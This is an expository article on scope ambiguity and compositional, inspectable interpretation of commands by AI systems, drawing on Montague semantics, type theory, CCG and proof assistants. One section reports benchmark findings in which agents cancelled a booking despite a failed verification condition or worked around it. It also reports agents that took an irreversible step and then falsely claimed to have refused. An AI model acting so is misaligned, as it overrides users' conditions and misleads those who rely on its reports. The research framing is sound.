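# Compositionality and inspectability of AI systems' interpretation of natural-language instructions

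## What it means to inspect how a system reads a command

People now give computers many commands in ordinary language, and a system has to settle what a command requires before it can act. The command "Copy a report to every folder", for example, can be read in two ways. Suppose there are three reports and four folders, and each folder should end up with exactly one copy. The user may want some report in every folder, no matter which (the any-report reading), or the same report in all four (the same-report reading).

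On the any-report reading, the system chooses one of three reports for each of four folders, which gives 3⁴ = 81 acceptable outcomes. On the same-report reading, it chooses one report for all four folders, which gives 3. These 3 are among the 81, because putting the same report in every folder also satisfies the any-report reading.

This makes it hard to tell from a system's behavior which reading it took. If the folders hold different reports, the system either took the any-report reading or made a mistake. If all four hold the same report, it could have taken either reading. Under the any-report reading, a system that picked at random for each folder would produce that result in 3 runs out of 81, or about 4%, but a system that always took the first file on the list would produce it every time.

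The two readings come from scope, the part of a sentence that a word such as "every" or "a" applies to. Word order gives a hint about scope. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, discuss "A child climbed every tree", which is built like the folder command. They cite evidence that English speakers generally prefer the reading that follows the word order, in which one child climbed all the trees. But in "A flag hung in front of every window", an example from University of Notre Dame lecture notes, the natural reading is one flag per window. Knowledge of the world can also rule out a reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), nobody who hears that someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds thinks it is the same person each time.

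The same entry separates ambiguity from generality. A person who plans to visit "one of my sisters" has not specified which sister, but the phrase has only one meaning. The folder command is both general and ambiguous. It is general because the any-report reading leaves open which report goes in which folder, and ambiguous because 81 outcomes would satisfy the user on one reading and only 3 on the other. Some philosophers dispute that scope cases are true ambiguities and attribute the extra reading to how people use the sentence. Either way, a user who wanted the same report in every folder and got a mixture has the wrong result.

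### What outcomes and logs can reveal

Real commands raise the same difficulty. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are language models connected to tools such as e-mail and file programs. One instruction used the verb "finalize", which could mean save or send. Claude Opus 4.7 took it to mean save, the safer choice, and never mentioned the alternative. Someone who saw only the saved file could not tell whether the model had chosen carefully or been lucky. Liu and colleagues describe five cases of this kind, and no model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of them. They call the harmless cases "safety-by-luck" and offer these case notes as hypotheses for further study.

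A log of the agent's steps can narrow down how it might have read a command. Another task in the same benchmark was to cancel a booking, with the condition "do not cancel unless traveler verification succeeds", and the researchers had set the verification tool to return an error. Five of seven models cancelled anyway, and the logs show that they did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped verification, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the error and went ahead, and Opus 4.7 confirmed the traveller's identity from the account record instead. But the log does not show how Opus read the condition. It may have taken "verification" to cover any confirmation of identity, or it may have understood the condition as the user meant it and then worked around it.

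Repeating the command helps only up to a point. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent given an underspecified instruction may follow different reasonable strategies from one run to the next, so its reading of the command may also change between runs. A better test uses a situation in which the readings lead to different results. Suppose access rules bar each report from at least one folder but allow at least one report in every folder. A system using the any-report reading can still carry out the command, while one using the same-report reading has to stop or ask.

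### Readings, logical forms and denotations

A reading is what a system takes a command to require. A logical form is a formula or program in a formal language that expresses a reading without ambiguity. The folder command has two logical forms, one for each reading. A semantic parser is a program that maps sentences to logical forms.

*Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (Liang, 2016) gives the example "What is the largest prime less than 10?", which becomes the logical form max(primes ∩ (−∞, 10)). A separate component, the executor, then evaluates this form by taking the primes below 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7) and returning the largest, 7. Similarly, the command "Cancel all my meetings after 4pm tomorrow" becomes a call to a calendar program, and the executor removes the meetings.

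An expression's denotation is what it picks out. The denotation of "primes" is a set of numbers, and the denotation of the whole question is 7. For a command, it is convenient to treat the set of acceptable outcomes as the denotation, so the folder command denotes a set of 81 outcomes on one reading and 3 on the other. Liang points out that a person can understand the question about primes without working out the answer. Likewise, a person can check a command's logical form before any file moves.

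Inferring the logical form from the result is much less reliable. The formula max(primes ∩ (−∞, 11)) also returns 7. Parsers often learn from questions paired only with correct answers, so they have to give credit to every derivation (the record of steps that built a logical form) that leads to the right answer. In Liang's example, a parser assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 to four derivations, and only those at 0.4 and 0.1 give the right answer. Training pushes these two towards 0.8 and 0.2 and the others towards zero. If the derivation that started at 0.4 misread the question, training has made that misreading more likely.

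### Language models, training and prompting

Most systems that now take commands in ordinary language rely on a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A neural network is a program that uses a very large set of adjustable values to turn numbers into other numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each word or word fragment into a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other words into each word's list.

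Training changes a model's adjustable values so that it does better on a set of examples. Prompting changes only the text the model receives. A held-out test uses examples that the developers kept out of training, so a model cannot score well just by memorizing its training examples.

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, used all three. They wanted models to list the possible readings of an ambiguous request, with an answer for each. In the prompting condition, they instructed models to do this. In the training condition, they rewarded a small model for covering more of the valid answers when a request was ambiguous, and for not inventing extra readings when it was clear. For questions about databases, they trained on 1,026 ambiguous requests and 2,380 unambiguous ones. The held-out test used a different collection, built on real databases with more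 complicated structures.

### Compositional and inspectable are different properties

A reading of a command is compositional if the meanings of the command's parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. This applies the principle of compositionality to commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes the principle as a fundamental presupposition of most contemporary work on meaning. The principle allows for ambiguity because the same words can combine in different ways. In "big dogs and cats", "big" can combine with "dogs" alone or with "dogs and cats". The two readings of the folder command also use the same words, and many accounts attribute the difference to the order in which "a report" and "every folder" enter the structure. Idioms are harder to explain this way. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, give the example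 of "pull strings", whose usual meaning has little to do with pulling or with strings.

A system's reading of a command is inspectable if it exists in a form that someone can examine part by part and that determines what the system does. A form can have either property without the other.

Many neural semantic parsers produce readings that people can inspect, but they do not build those readings from the meanings of a sentence's parts. Donatelli and Koller (2023), in *Compositionality in Computational Linguistics*, describe sequence-to-sequence models, which learn to map one string of symbols directly onto another and have no built-in linguistic structure. Such a model can turn a sentence into a database query that anyone with the training can read, and the database will run exactly that query. However, no rule ties each part of the query to a part of the sentence.

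The opposite case is a network that combines meanings step by step, but only in its internal numbers. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models arrive at something like compositional analysis, at least in some instances, from training on text alone. Donatelli and Koller note that people can't easily interpret those internal numbers. If both claims are right, a model could compose its reading of the folder command correctly without giving the user anything to check.

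### Formulas, verbal accounts and internal states

Someone who wants to inspect how a system reads a command can look at a formula that the system then executes, an account it gives in words, or its internal states.

The formula is the most reliable thing to inspect. Saparina and Lapata give the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". If the budget limit covers both genres, the condition in the database query is `(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20`. If it covers only thrillers, the condition has no brackets, because the database language applies AND before OR. If every horror film in the database had a budget of 20 million, both queries would return the same list, but a reader could still tell the queries apart. The formula is also faithful, meaning that it shows the reading the system acts on, provided the system runs the query it displays.

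A formula can match a sentence's grammar and still not express what the speaker meant. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a program that checks logical formulas written by language models against formulas that a grammar derives from the same sentence. In 42 cases, all with sentences of the form "As are not B", the program accepted a formula that disagreed with the benchmark's answer. For a sentence such as "Cats are not dogs", the accepted formula would amount to "not every cat is a dog", which is true if even one cat is not a dog. The grammar allows that reading, but ordinary speakers mean that no cat is a dog, so someone still has to compare the formula with what the user wanted.

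Verbal accounts are easier for most people to read, but nothing guarantees that they match the action. Liu and colleagues report agents that carried out an irreversible step and afterwards claimed to have refused. For tasks that change something, they therefore give each run two scores, one from a program that searches the log for the forbidden action and one from a language model that judges the agent's final message. Verbal accounts can also be incomplete. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that when models explained questions they had correctly judged ambiguous, they named scope as the source of the problem much less often than people did. Scope is also the source of the ambiguity in the folder command. Finally, a verbal account can be as ambiguous as the command, as when a system replies "I will copy a report to every folder" without indicating which reading it chose.

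The internal states are the numbers that a network computes while it processes the command. Researchers often study them with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from those numbers. For instance, a probe might predict whether the network is about to follow the same-report reading of the command. But *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues, 2024) stresses that information affects behaviour only if the network's later processing uses it. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so to show that the network uses it, a researcher has to remove or alter it and see whether different files end up in the folders.

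### Compositional behaviour and compositional representation

McCurdy and colleagues define a model's behaviour as compositional if, whenever it gives correct outputs for the parts of an input, alone or in other combinations, it also gives a correct output for the whole. Most of the researchers they surveyed accepted this as a working definition. It applies both to inputs the model has seen before and to new ones. It doesn't specify how the model produces its outputs, so a system with a stored answer for every command in a test would satisfy it on that test.

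A system represents a command compositionally if it has internal parts that correspond to parts of the command and combines them to interpret it. In one sense, this is true of every neural network. As McCurdy and colleagues point out, an activation computed directly from a list of numbers is always the sum of what the list's left and right halves contribute. But those halves don't correspond to phrases such as "a report" or "every folder", and a useful claim of compositionality has to name parts that mean something to people.

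Nefdt and Potts make a similar distinction for human language. Someone's use of "better late than never" may look compositional from the outside and still have the characteristics of a memorised phrase. They call this outcome compositionality, and reserve process compositionality for cases where people carry out the steps of the analysis. Testing with new combinations makes memorisation a less likely explanation of good behaviour, but does not identify the process that produced it.

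### Which evidence answers which question

Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) found in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* that several models could identify the scope reading that people prefer, with over 90% accuracy in some cases. A high score on a behavioural test like this is good evidence of a model's tendencies across many sentences, but a user can't learn from it which reading led to this morning's copying. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish, using the folder command as an example.

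| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Formal theory | Can explicit rules derive both readings from the words, and what do such rules guarantee? |
| Systems that write out their reading | Is there an exact statement of the reading before any file moves, and does it control the copying? |
| Training experiments | Can a system that learned "a report" and "every folder" in other sentences handle them together? |
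| Tests of general-purpose language models | Across many commands, how often does the model act as the user intended? |
| Measurements inside models | Do the internal states distinguish the two readings, and does the model use that difference? |
| Studies of people checking readings | Does a user who wanted any report in each folder notice that the system plans to use only one? |

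## Translating a command into a typed formula, step by step

If the two readings of "Copy a report to every folder" come from combining the same words in different ways, it should be possible to write out both combinations step by step. Researchers in formal semantics, which describes sentence meanings mathematically, have studied such cases since around 1970. They give each word an exact meaning and combine these meanings by rule until a single formula is left.

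### Grammar and meaning as two algebras

Much of this work goes back to the logician Richard Montague. In *Universal grammar*, Montague (1970) saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians, and described grammar and meaning as two algebras. An algebra is a set of objects with operations that build objects in the set out of others, such as the whole numbers with addition. The objects in the algebra of grammar are words and phrases, and one operation might join "every" to a noun. Each grammatical operation has a counterpart in the algebra of meaning, which combines meanings instead of words and phrases.

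A homomorphism links the two algebras. This is a mapping that preserves operations, and counting letters is a simple example. "Re" has 2 letters, "port" has 4, and "report" has 6, so it makes no difference whether you join the strings and then count or count first and then add. Montague required the mapping from expressions to meanings to work in the same way:

h(F(α, β)) = G(h(α), h(β))

Here F is a grammatical operation, G is its counterpart for meanings, and h gives the meaning of an expression. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, state this as a pair of rules. The grammar rule specifies which two kinds of expression form a third, and the meaning rule specifies how to interpret the third from the interpretations of the other two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) gives the example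 "walk and sing". If "walk" means the set of walkers and "sing" the set of singers, the rule for "and" takes the members the two sets share. It follows, without an extra rule, that anyone who walks and sings also walks.

Fixing the meanings of the basic words and the operations on meanings determines exactly one homomorphism that extends them to the whole language. An inspector who has approved the word entries and the rules therefore knows that nothing else can contribute to an expression's meaning.

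A mapping gives only one output for each input, so to allow for ambiguity, Montague defined the mapping on disambiguated expressions, each of which the grammar can build in only one way. A separate relation connects these expressions to ordinary strings of words, and a string is grammatically ambiguous if it is connected to more than one of them. The folder command is one string with two derivations, each with one meaning.

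### Types, functions and lambda notation

A type is a label for a kind of meaning, and it determines what that meaning can combine with. Montague started from two basic types, e for entities (individual things) and t for truth values, and built function types out of them. Lambda notation lets us write functions without naming them.

| Notation | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | A thing | Folder 2 |
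| t | True or false | The value of "Folder 2 is a folder" |
| e→t | A function from things to truth values | "folder", which returns true for folders and false for everything else |
| λx.B | The function that takes x and returns B | λx.x+1, which turns 4 into 5 |
| f(a) | Function application, the result of giving a to f | folder(Folder 2), which is true |

A command is not true or false, so it needs some adjustment before it fits this scheme. The simplest is to treat it as a condition on the end state, meaning the state of the files when the system has finished. A system has carried out the command if the condition is true of that state. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Montague himself suggested how to deal with imperatives, in a footnote of 1973.) This leaves out who did the copying and in what order. Let copied(x,y) be true when y contains a copy of x. The verb is then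 a function that takes the thing to be copied, then the destination:

copy = λx.λy.copied(x,y), of type e→(e→t)

Translating "Copy Report 1 to Folder 2" now takes two steps. Applying the verb to Report 1 produces λy.copied(Report 1, y), which has type e→t and is true of any place that contains a copy of Report 1. Applying this function to Folder 2 produces copied(Report 1, Folder 2), of type t. The word "to" only marks which argument is the destination, so it adds nothing to the formula.

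Montague's full system also has types for senses, which let a meaning depend on how things might have been. "John seeks a unicorn" needs them because it can be true even if there are no unicorns. So does a command such as "Look for a report on last year's sales", which a system can carry out even if no such report exists. The folder command only concerns where files end up, so the types e and t are enough.

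### The meanings of "every" and "a"

Unlike "folder 2", the phrase "every folder" doesn't refer to a single thing. Montague treated it as denoting a set of properties, those that all folders have. Equivalently, the phrase denotes a function that takes a property, of type e→t, and returns true if every folder has it, so the phrase has type (e→t)→t.

The word "every" has to produce such a function from a noun, and so does "a":

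every = λP.λQ.∀y(P(y)→Q(y))

a = λP.λQ.∃x(P(x)∧Q(x))

The symbol ∀y means "for every y", ∃x means "there is an x such that", and ∧ means "and". The arrow means "if … then" in a formula and marks a function in a type. The noun supplies the property P, and the rest of the sentence supplies the property Q. Both words have the type (e→t)→((e→t)→t).

Applying "every" to "folder" replaces P with folder throughout, and "a report" works the same way:

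every folder = λQ.∀y(folder(y)→Q(y)), of type (e→t)→t

a report = λQ.∃x(report(x)∧Q(x)), of type (e→t)→t

The next step is to combine the verb with "a report", but neither can apply to the other because their types don't match. The verb takes an argument of type e, but "a report" has type (e→t)→t. "A report" takes an argument of type e→t, but the verb has type e→(e→t).

The clash arises only when a quantified phrase, such as "a report" or "every folder", combines with a verb that still lacks more than one argument. In "Copy Report 1 to every folder", the verb combines with Report 1 first and becomes a function of type e→t, which is what "every folder" takes. The result is ∀y(folder(y)→copied(Report 1, y)), and no repair is needed. Coppock (2019), in *Problem of Quantifiers in Object Position & Presupposition*, shows the same clash in "Björn loves everyone", where "loves" has yet to combine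 with its subject. Semanticists have repaired it by moving the phrase, changing its type, or adding new ways to combine meanings.

### Moving the phrase

Quantifier raising, which the linguist Robert May proposed in 1977, moves the quantified phrase to the front of the structure before interpretation. The movement is covert, so it doesn't change the spoken or written word order. To interpret the result, Erlewine (2019) puts a variable of type e in the phrase's original position and a λ for that variable just below its new one. The λ and everything under it form a function of type e→t, which the moved phrase can take as its argument.

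The folder command has two quantified phrases. Either can move first, and the one that moves second ends up outermost. This table shows every step after both variables are in place.

| Step | Type | Any-report reading | Same-report reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the verb both variables | t | copied(x,y) | copied(x,y) |
| Add a λ for one variable | e→t | λx.copied(x,y) | λy.copied(x,y) |
| Apply the phrase that moved first | t | ∃x(report(x)∧copied(x,y)) | ∀y(folder(y)→copied(x,y)) |
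| Add a λ for the other variable | e→t | λy.∃x(report(x)∧copied(x,y)) | λx.∀y(folder(y)→copied(x,y)) |
| Apply the phrase that moved second | t | ∀y(folder(y)→∃x(report(x)∧copied(x,y))) | ∃x(report(x)∧∀y(folder(y)→copied(x,y))) |

The last row contains the two logical forms of the command. On the any-report reading, every folder contains a copy of some report, possibly a different one for each folder. On the same-report reading, there is some report that every folder contains a copy of. The two formulas have the same parts in a different order, and whichever phrase comes first, "every folder" or "a report", takes wide scope. Neither formula limits a folder to one copy, so that limit remains a separate condition on the end state.

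Montague (1973) used a similar method in *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English*. He gave rules for a small part of English, which he kept as simple as he could while still covering the puzzling cases of quantification he knew of. For one reading of "Every man loves a woman", his grammar joins "every man" to "loves a woman". For the other, it first builds "Every man loves him₁", where "him₁" is a placeholder, and then a special rule replaces the placeholder with "a woman". Many researchers disliked the artificial placeholder. A later method, Cooper storage, sets the meanings of noun phrases aside and retrieves them at different stages, and the order of retrieval decides the scope.

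The philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier objected that the only reason to use devices like these is to save the principle of compositionality, because the visible structure of such sentences is not ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Montague tied meaning to the derivation, not to the visible structure, and that two derivations can produce the same structure. Someone inspecting a command therefore needs the derivation or the formula, not just a diagram of how the words group together.

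Another option is to deny that the sentence is ambiguous, but this fails for sentences whose readings are logically independent. On this view, the grammar supplies only the weaker reading, with "every" outermost, and listeners infer the stronger one when they know more. That is possible for the folder command, because any outcome where every folder gets the same report also satisfies the weaker reading. But the readings of "Every woman loves one man" are independent if "one" means "exactly one", and so are those of "Copy exactly one report to every folder". Giving each folder a single, different report satisfies only the reading with "every" outermost, while copying Report 1 to every folder and Report 2 to Folder 1 as well satisfies only the reading with "exactly one" outermost.

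With free movement, a program might never finish listing the possibilities. Barker solved this problem by building a logic that matches quantifier raising, so that every meaningful derivation in one has an equivalent in the other. The logic is decidable (a program can always determine whether a derivation exists), and each sentence has a finite number of readings. A checker can therefore list every reading that the grammar allows for a command.

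### Changing the type of the phrase

Type shifting leaves every phrase where it is and gives "a report" a more complex type, so that it can take the verb as its argument:

a report = λR.λy.∃x(report(x)∧R(x)(y)), of type (e→(e→t))→(e→t)

Here R stands for a verb with two open arguments. Applying this to "copy" gives λy.∃x(report(x)∧copied(x,y)), which has type e→t and is true of any place that contains a copy of some report. "Every folder" takes this function directly as its argument, giving the any-report formula.

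The same-report formula needs a higher type for "a report", one that takes the verb and then the other quantified phrase:

a report = λR.λT.∃x(report(x)∧T(λy.R(x)(y))), of type (e→(e→t))→(((e→t)→t)→t)

Applying this to "copy" gives λT.∃x(report(x)∧T(λy.copied(x,y))). "Every folder" then replaces T, which puts it inside the scope of "a report" and gives ∃x(report(x)∧∀y(folder(y)→copied(x,y))).

In the raising derivation, both readings had the same types at every step. With type shifting, "a report" has a different type in each reading, so someone can tell the readings apart by looking at that node alone.

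### Adding ways to combine meanings

Bumford and Charlow (2024), in *Effect-driven interpretation*, borrow their repair from programming languages, where an effect is anything a piece of code does besides returning a value. They compare two functions that add numbers. One only returns the sum, while the other also prints a message. A program that adds 3 and 7 and multiplies the result by 5 gets 50 with either function, and the surrounding code doesn't have to change. They treat "every folder" the same way. It goes where a name would go and supplies a thing of type e to the verb, but it also has the effect of running through all the folders.

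For quantified phrases, they write this type as C e, where C α is short for (α→t)→t. So "every folder" keeps the type it had before, and the label makes the e inside it visible. They then add a general rule. If two meanings can combine, they can still combine when one of them comes with an effect, and the effect passes to the result. The verb can therefore combine with "a report" without any movement:

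copy a report = λc.∃x(report(x)∧c(λy.copied(x,y))), of type C (e→t)

The variable c stands for whatever the rest of the sentence will do with this meaning. The next node joins this to "every folder", of type C e. Both sides now have an effect, and there are two ways to merge them into a single C t:

λc.∃x(report(x)∧∀y(folder(y)→c(copied(x,y))))

λc.∀y(folder(y)→∃x(report(x)∧c(copied(x,y))))

The last step, called lowering, replaces c with λp.p, the function that returns its input unchanged. This gives the same-report formula in the first case and the any-report formula in the second.

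Bumford and Charlow's example is "someone admires everyone". The reading that follows the word order needs only one rule, which combines the two effects from left to right. The other reading needs a longer sequence of steps, which puts the right-hand effect outside the left-hand one and then flattens the two layers into one. They suggest that this difference might explain a preference for readings that follow the word order. On their account, the same-report reading of the folder command is simpler to derive, whereas the any-report reading was simpler in the type-shifting analysis above. A system that always picked the shortest derivation would therefore interpret the command differently depending on which theory its designers had chosen.

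The two ways of merging are separate rules, so a designer can remove one. Bumford and Charlow note that a grammar can enforce left-to-right scope by leaving out the sequence that reverses it. A command language built this way would give "Copy a report to every folder" only the same-report reading, and users who wanted the other reading would have to rephrase.

The approach also covers phrases that are difficult for reasons other than scope. Bumford and Charlow treat "the planet" as a computation that returns a planet if there is exactly one and otherwise fails. So "Copy the report to every folder" fails when there are three reports, and a system that evaluates "the report" first can discover this before it copies anything. A pronoun such as "it" takes its referent from the context. The same rules combine all these phrases with verbs, and Bumford and Charlow's short program goes through the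 rules to find every way two types can combine.

### What an inspector can check at each node

Every node of a derivation has a type, a rule and a formula, and an inspector can check each separately. The type check is the easiest to automate. "Copy report to every folder" fails it, because the verb takes an argument of type e and the bare noun "report" has type e→t. People often leave out articles when they write commands, so a practical grammar needs a rule that inserts either "a" or "the", and the inspector will see in the derivation which one was inserted.

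Well-typed formulas can still be wrong. Swapping the two conditions in the entry for "every", to give λP.λQ.∀y(Q(y)→P(y)), wouldn't change its type. But the any-report formula would then require that only folders contain copies of reports, and a system that copied nothing would satisfy it. Similarly, if the entry for "a" used → instead of ∧, the inner formula would be ∃x(report(x)→copied(x,y)), which is true whenever something exists that isn't a report. Both errors are easier to spot in the word entries than in a long final formula.

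The order of the verb's arguments also needs checking. Because reports and folders both have type e, the types allow copied(y,x), which would mean copying folders into reports. A grammar with separate types for files and folders would reject that formula.

These checks can't show which reading the user wanted, because both derivations of the folder command pass every type check and end in type t. An inspector can tell the derivations apart by looking at which phrase applied last or by evaluating the formulas on an example. Suppose Folders 1 and 2 contain Report 1, Folders 3 and 4 contain Report 2, and no folder contains Report 3. The inner part of the any-report formula, ∃x(report(x)∧copied(x,y)), is true for each of the four folders, so the whole formula is true. The inner part of the same-report formula, ∀y(folder(y)→copied(x,y)), is false for every report, because Folder 3 lacks Report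 1, Folder 1 lacks Report 2, and all four folders lack Report 3. The whole formula is therefore false.

Comparing formulas by what they require is safer than comparing them by how they look. In Montague's approach, the formula is only a convenient way to write down a meaning, so any equivalent formula is equally acceptable. The any-report condition could also be written as "there is no folder without a copy of a report", which uses two negations and no ∀.

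### Grammars that include word order

The types used so far ignore word order, and by themselves they would also accept "Report 1 copy to Folder 2". Combinatory categorial grammar (CCG) fixes this by recording on which side of a word its argument must stand. A phrase of category X/Y takes a Y on its right to form an X, and a phrase of category X\Y takes a Y on its left. With S for a complete command, NP for a noun phrase and PP for a phrase like "to Folder 2", the verb's category is:

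copy = (S/PP)/NP

The verb first takes a noun phrase on its right, which makes S/PP, then a "to" phrase on its right, which makes S. "Report 1 copy to Folder 2" does not parse, because the noun phrase is on the wrong side. Each category comes with a lambda term, so a program that finds the grammatical structure also builds the formula.

Quantified phrases get raised categories, which are directional versions of the shifted types. "A report" can have the category (S/PP)\((S/PP)/NP), so it takes a verb like "copy" on its left and leaves a phrase that still needs a "to" phrase. "To every folder" can have the category S\(S/PP). Combining the words from left to right produces the any-report formula. The same-report formula requires the higher type for "a report", whose category is (S/(S\(S/PP)))\((S/PP)/NP).

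CCG can also compose two functions before either has its argument. "A report" and "to every folder" can join first, into a phrase of category S\((S/PP)/NP) that takes the verb last. This is useful for commands like "Copy a report to every folder and an invoice to every archive", where "and" joins two such phrases that share one verb. Composition also means that one reading can have several derivations. Joining "a report" and "to every folder" first gives the same any-report formula as working from left to right, so a program that lists the readings of a command should count distinct formulas, not derivations.

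### Grammars that separate structure from wording

Grammatical Framework (GF), a programming language for writing grammars, divides the work differently. Moisio and colleagues trace the division to the logician Haskell Curry, who distinguished the underlying structure of a sentence from the way a language turns that structure into strings. GF's abstract syntax lists categories and the functions that combine them. A concrete syntax then specifies how to write each function in a particular language. A small grammar for the folder command could look like this:

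```
-- abstract syntax
cat Command ; NP ; N ; Det ;
fun
  Copy   : NP -> NP -> Command ;
  Phrase : Det -> N -> NP ;
  a_Det, every_Det   : Det ;
  report_N, folder_N : N ;

-- concrete syntax for English
lincat Command, NP, N, Det = Str ;
lin
  Copy item place = "copy" ++ item ++ "to" ++ place ;
  Phrase det noun = det ++ noun ;
  a_Det = "a" ; every_Det = "every" ;
  report_N = "report" ; folder_N = "folder" ;
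```

The `++` sign joins two strings with a space between them. The command corresponds to the tree `Copy (Phrase a_Det report_N) (Phrase every_Det folder_N)`. The categories act as types, so applying `Copy` to nouns instead of noun phrases, as in `Copy report_N folder_N`, is an error. With a second concrete syntax, GF could render the same tree in Finnish. GF can also compute with trees, which is how Moisio and colleagues turn them into logical formulas for their datasets.

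This grammar gives the folder command only one tree, so the tree doesn't show which reading the system chose. The choice of scope happens later, in the functions that turn the tree into a formula. To make the choice visible, a grammar writer can replace `Copy` with two functions, one for each reading, that both produce the original English command. The command then has two trees. Another concrete syntax could express them as "choose one report and copy it to every folder" and "for each folder, choose a report and copy it there", which a user could check without knowing any logic.

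### Checking the theory by machine

A derivation can be trusted only if its rules are correct, and a full grammar has too many rules to check reliably by eye. In *Formalizing Formal Semantics*, Chatzikyriakidis and Talman (2026) describe the Formal Atlas, a collection of semantic theories written in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Atlas includes all 17 grammar rules from Montague's 1973 paper and the 17 translation rules that go with them. It interprets each sentence both by translating it into Montague's logic and directly from the tree that the grammar builds, and Chatzikyriakidis and Talman proved that the two interpretations always agree. A reader can therefore rely on the translated formula in this system to match the meaning of the tree.

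The Atlas also tests what follows from a sentence. In one of Montague's best-known examples, "the temperature is ninety" and "the temperature rises" should not entail "ninety rises". Chatzikyriakidis and Talman built a model in which the temperature changes from one moment to the next while ninety stays the same. They proved that both premises are true and the conclusion false in this model, and that it satisfies all nine families of constraints they had implemented from Montague's paper. In total, Rocq rechecked 443 statements about Montague's paper and 225 about a related system by the logician Daniel Gallin.

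The first Rocq version of Montague's rules contained two mistakes. One gave verb phrases the wrong type, and the other made "necessarily" cover only the present moment. The proofs still passed because Rocq checks whether conclusions follow from the definitions, not whether the definitions match the paper. Only comparing the definitions with the original text revealed the mistakes. The formalisation also showed that Montague's rules, taken literally, cannot produce two of the examples in his own paper. Proving that the Atlas has found every reading of a sentence remains an open problem.

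A single developer built the Atlas, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to write definitions and to construct and repair proofs. In one experimental feature, a language model translates a claim in ordinary language into a formal statement, which Rocq then checks. Chatzikyriakidis and Talman warn that a successful check doesn't show that the formal statement expresses what the user meant. At the time of their report, the Atlas had entries for 230 sources, but only 43 of these had links to Rocq files. A related project, Linglib, is collecting analyses from many areas of linguistics in Lean, another proof assistant.

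## What the theory of compositional meaning proves and what it leaves open

Montague wrote down his rules, so anyone can check whether a formula follows from them. Most systems that take commands don't come with written rules, so we need a way to test whether their interpretations are compositional without relying on them. The mathematical theory provides such a test, but it also shows that a system can pass for reasons that don't help an inspector.

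### The substitution test

*Formal Features of Compositionality* (2001), by the logician Wilfrid Hodges, shows that an assignment of meanings is compositional exactly when replacing part of an expression with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. A single replacement that does change it therefore means the assignment is not compositional.

Pagin and Westerståhl, in their survey *Compositionality*, give a short proof. It starts from Montague's homomorphism condition, written here with m for meanings and r for the meaning rule that matches the grammatical operation F:

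m(F(a, b)) = r(m(a), m(b))

If such a rule exists, replacing the expression a with a synonym leaves both inputs to r unchanged, so the output stays the same. For the other direction, suppose that swapping synonyms never changes the meaning. To define r for two meanings p and q, we pick any expressions with those meanings that F can combine, and let r return the meaning of the combination. Any other choice would differ only by synonyms, so it would give the same result. The proof assumes that the parts of a meaningful expression also have meanings.

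The proof may replace several parts of an expression at once. Testing one replacement at a time is enough only if synonyms can always be used in the same places, and some can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "likely" and "probable", which mean much the same, but "Jacques is probable to leave" is hardly grammatical.

Suppose a user treats "folder" and "directory" as synonyms. A system copies Report 1 to all four when told to copy it to every folder, but to only two when told to copy it to every directory. Either the system gives the two words different meanings, or it doesn't build its reading from the meanings of the parts. The test needs more care if the commands say "a report" instead of "Report 1", because the system might compose both commands correctly but choose a different scope for each.

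In the equation, r depends only on the meanings of the immediate parts, so an inspector can check a derivation one node at a time. On a weaker version of the principle, the meaning of the whole depends on the individual words and the entire construction. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that speakers would then have to learn infinitely many constructions one by one. An inspector would also have to approve each construction separately.

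### Why any assignment can pass

If no two expressions share a meaning, there are no synonyms to swap and the test cannot fail. The rule is easy to write down:

r(m(a), m(b)) = m(F(a, b))

Each meaning belongs to only one expression, so the inputs to r identify a and b, and r can return whatever meaning their combination has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* illustrates this with a scrambled version of French. "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, as usual, but "le chat aboie" means that the cat dances and "le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. The list of sentences and their meanings is still a function from the parts to the whole.

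For languages that do have synonyms, Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, gives a trick that takes one line:

m′(a) = ⟨a, m(a)⟩

The new meaning of an expression, m′, is a pair of the expression and its old meaning. No two expressions have the same pair, so m′ is compositional, and anyone can recover the old meaning from the second half of the pair. By this standard, a system that looks up every command in a table of stored responses is compositional. A system that deletes all the reports whatever the user types is also compositional, because it gives every command the same meaning, and swapping one part of a command for another can't change it.

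Theo Janssen (1983) proved a similar result by changing the grammar instead of the meanings. For any set of strings that a program can list, there are grammatical operations that make a given assignment of meanings compositional. Westerståhl replies that this doesn't help someone who already has a grammar, because the proof uses a newly constructed grammar instead of theirs.

Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved a stronger result. It keeps the order in which the grammar joins expressions, and it allows only function application, the rule that applied "every" to "folder". For any assignment m, there is a new assignment μ such that, for all expressions s and t,

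μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

where s.t is s followed by t. To get the new meaning of a phrase, we apply the new meaning of its first part to that of its second. To get the old meaning of an expression back, we apply its new meaning to the expression itself.

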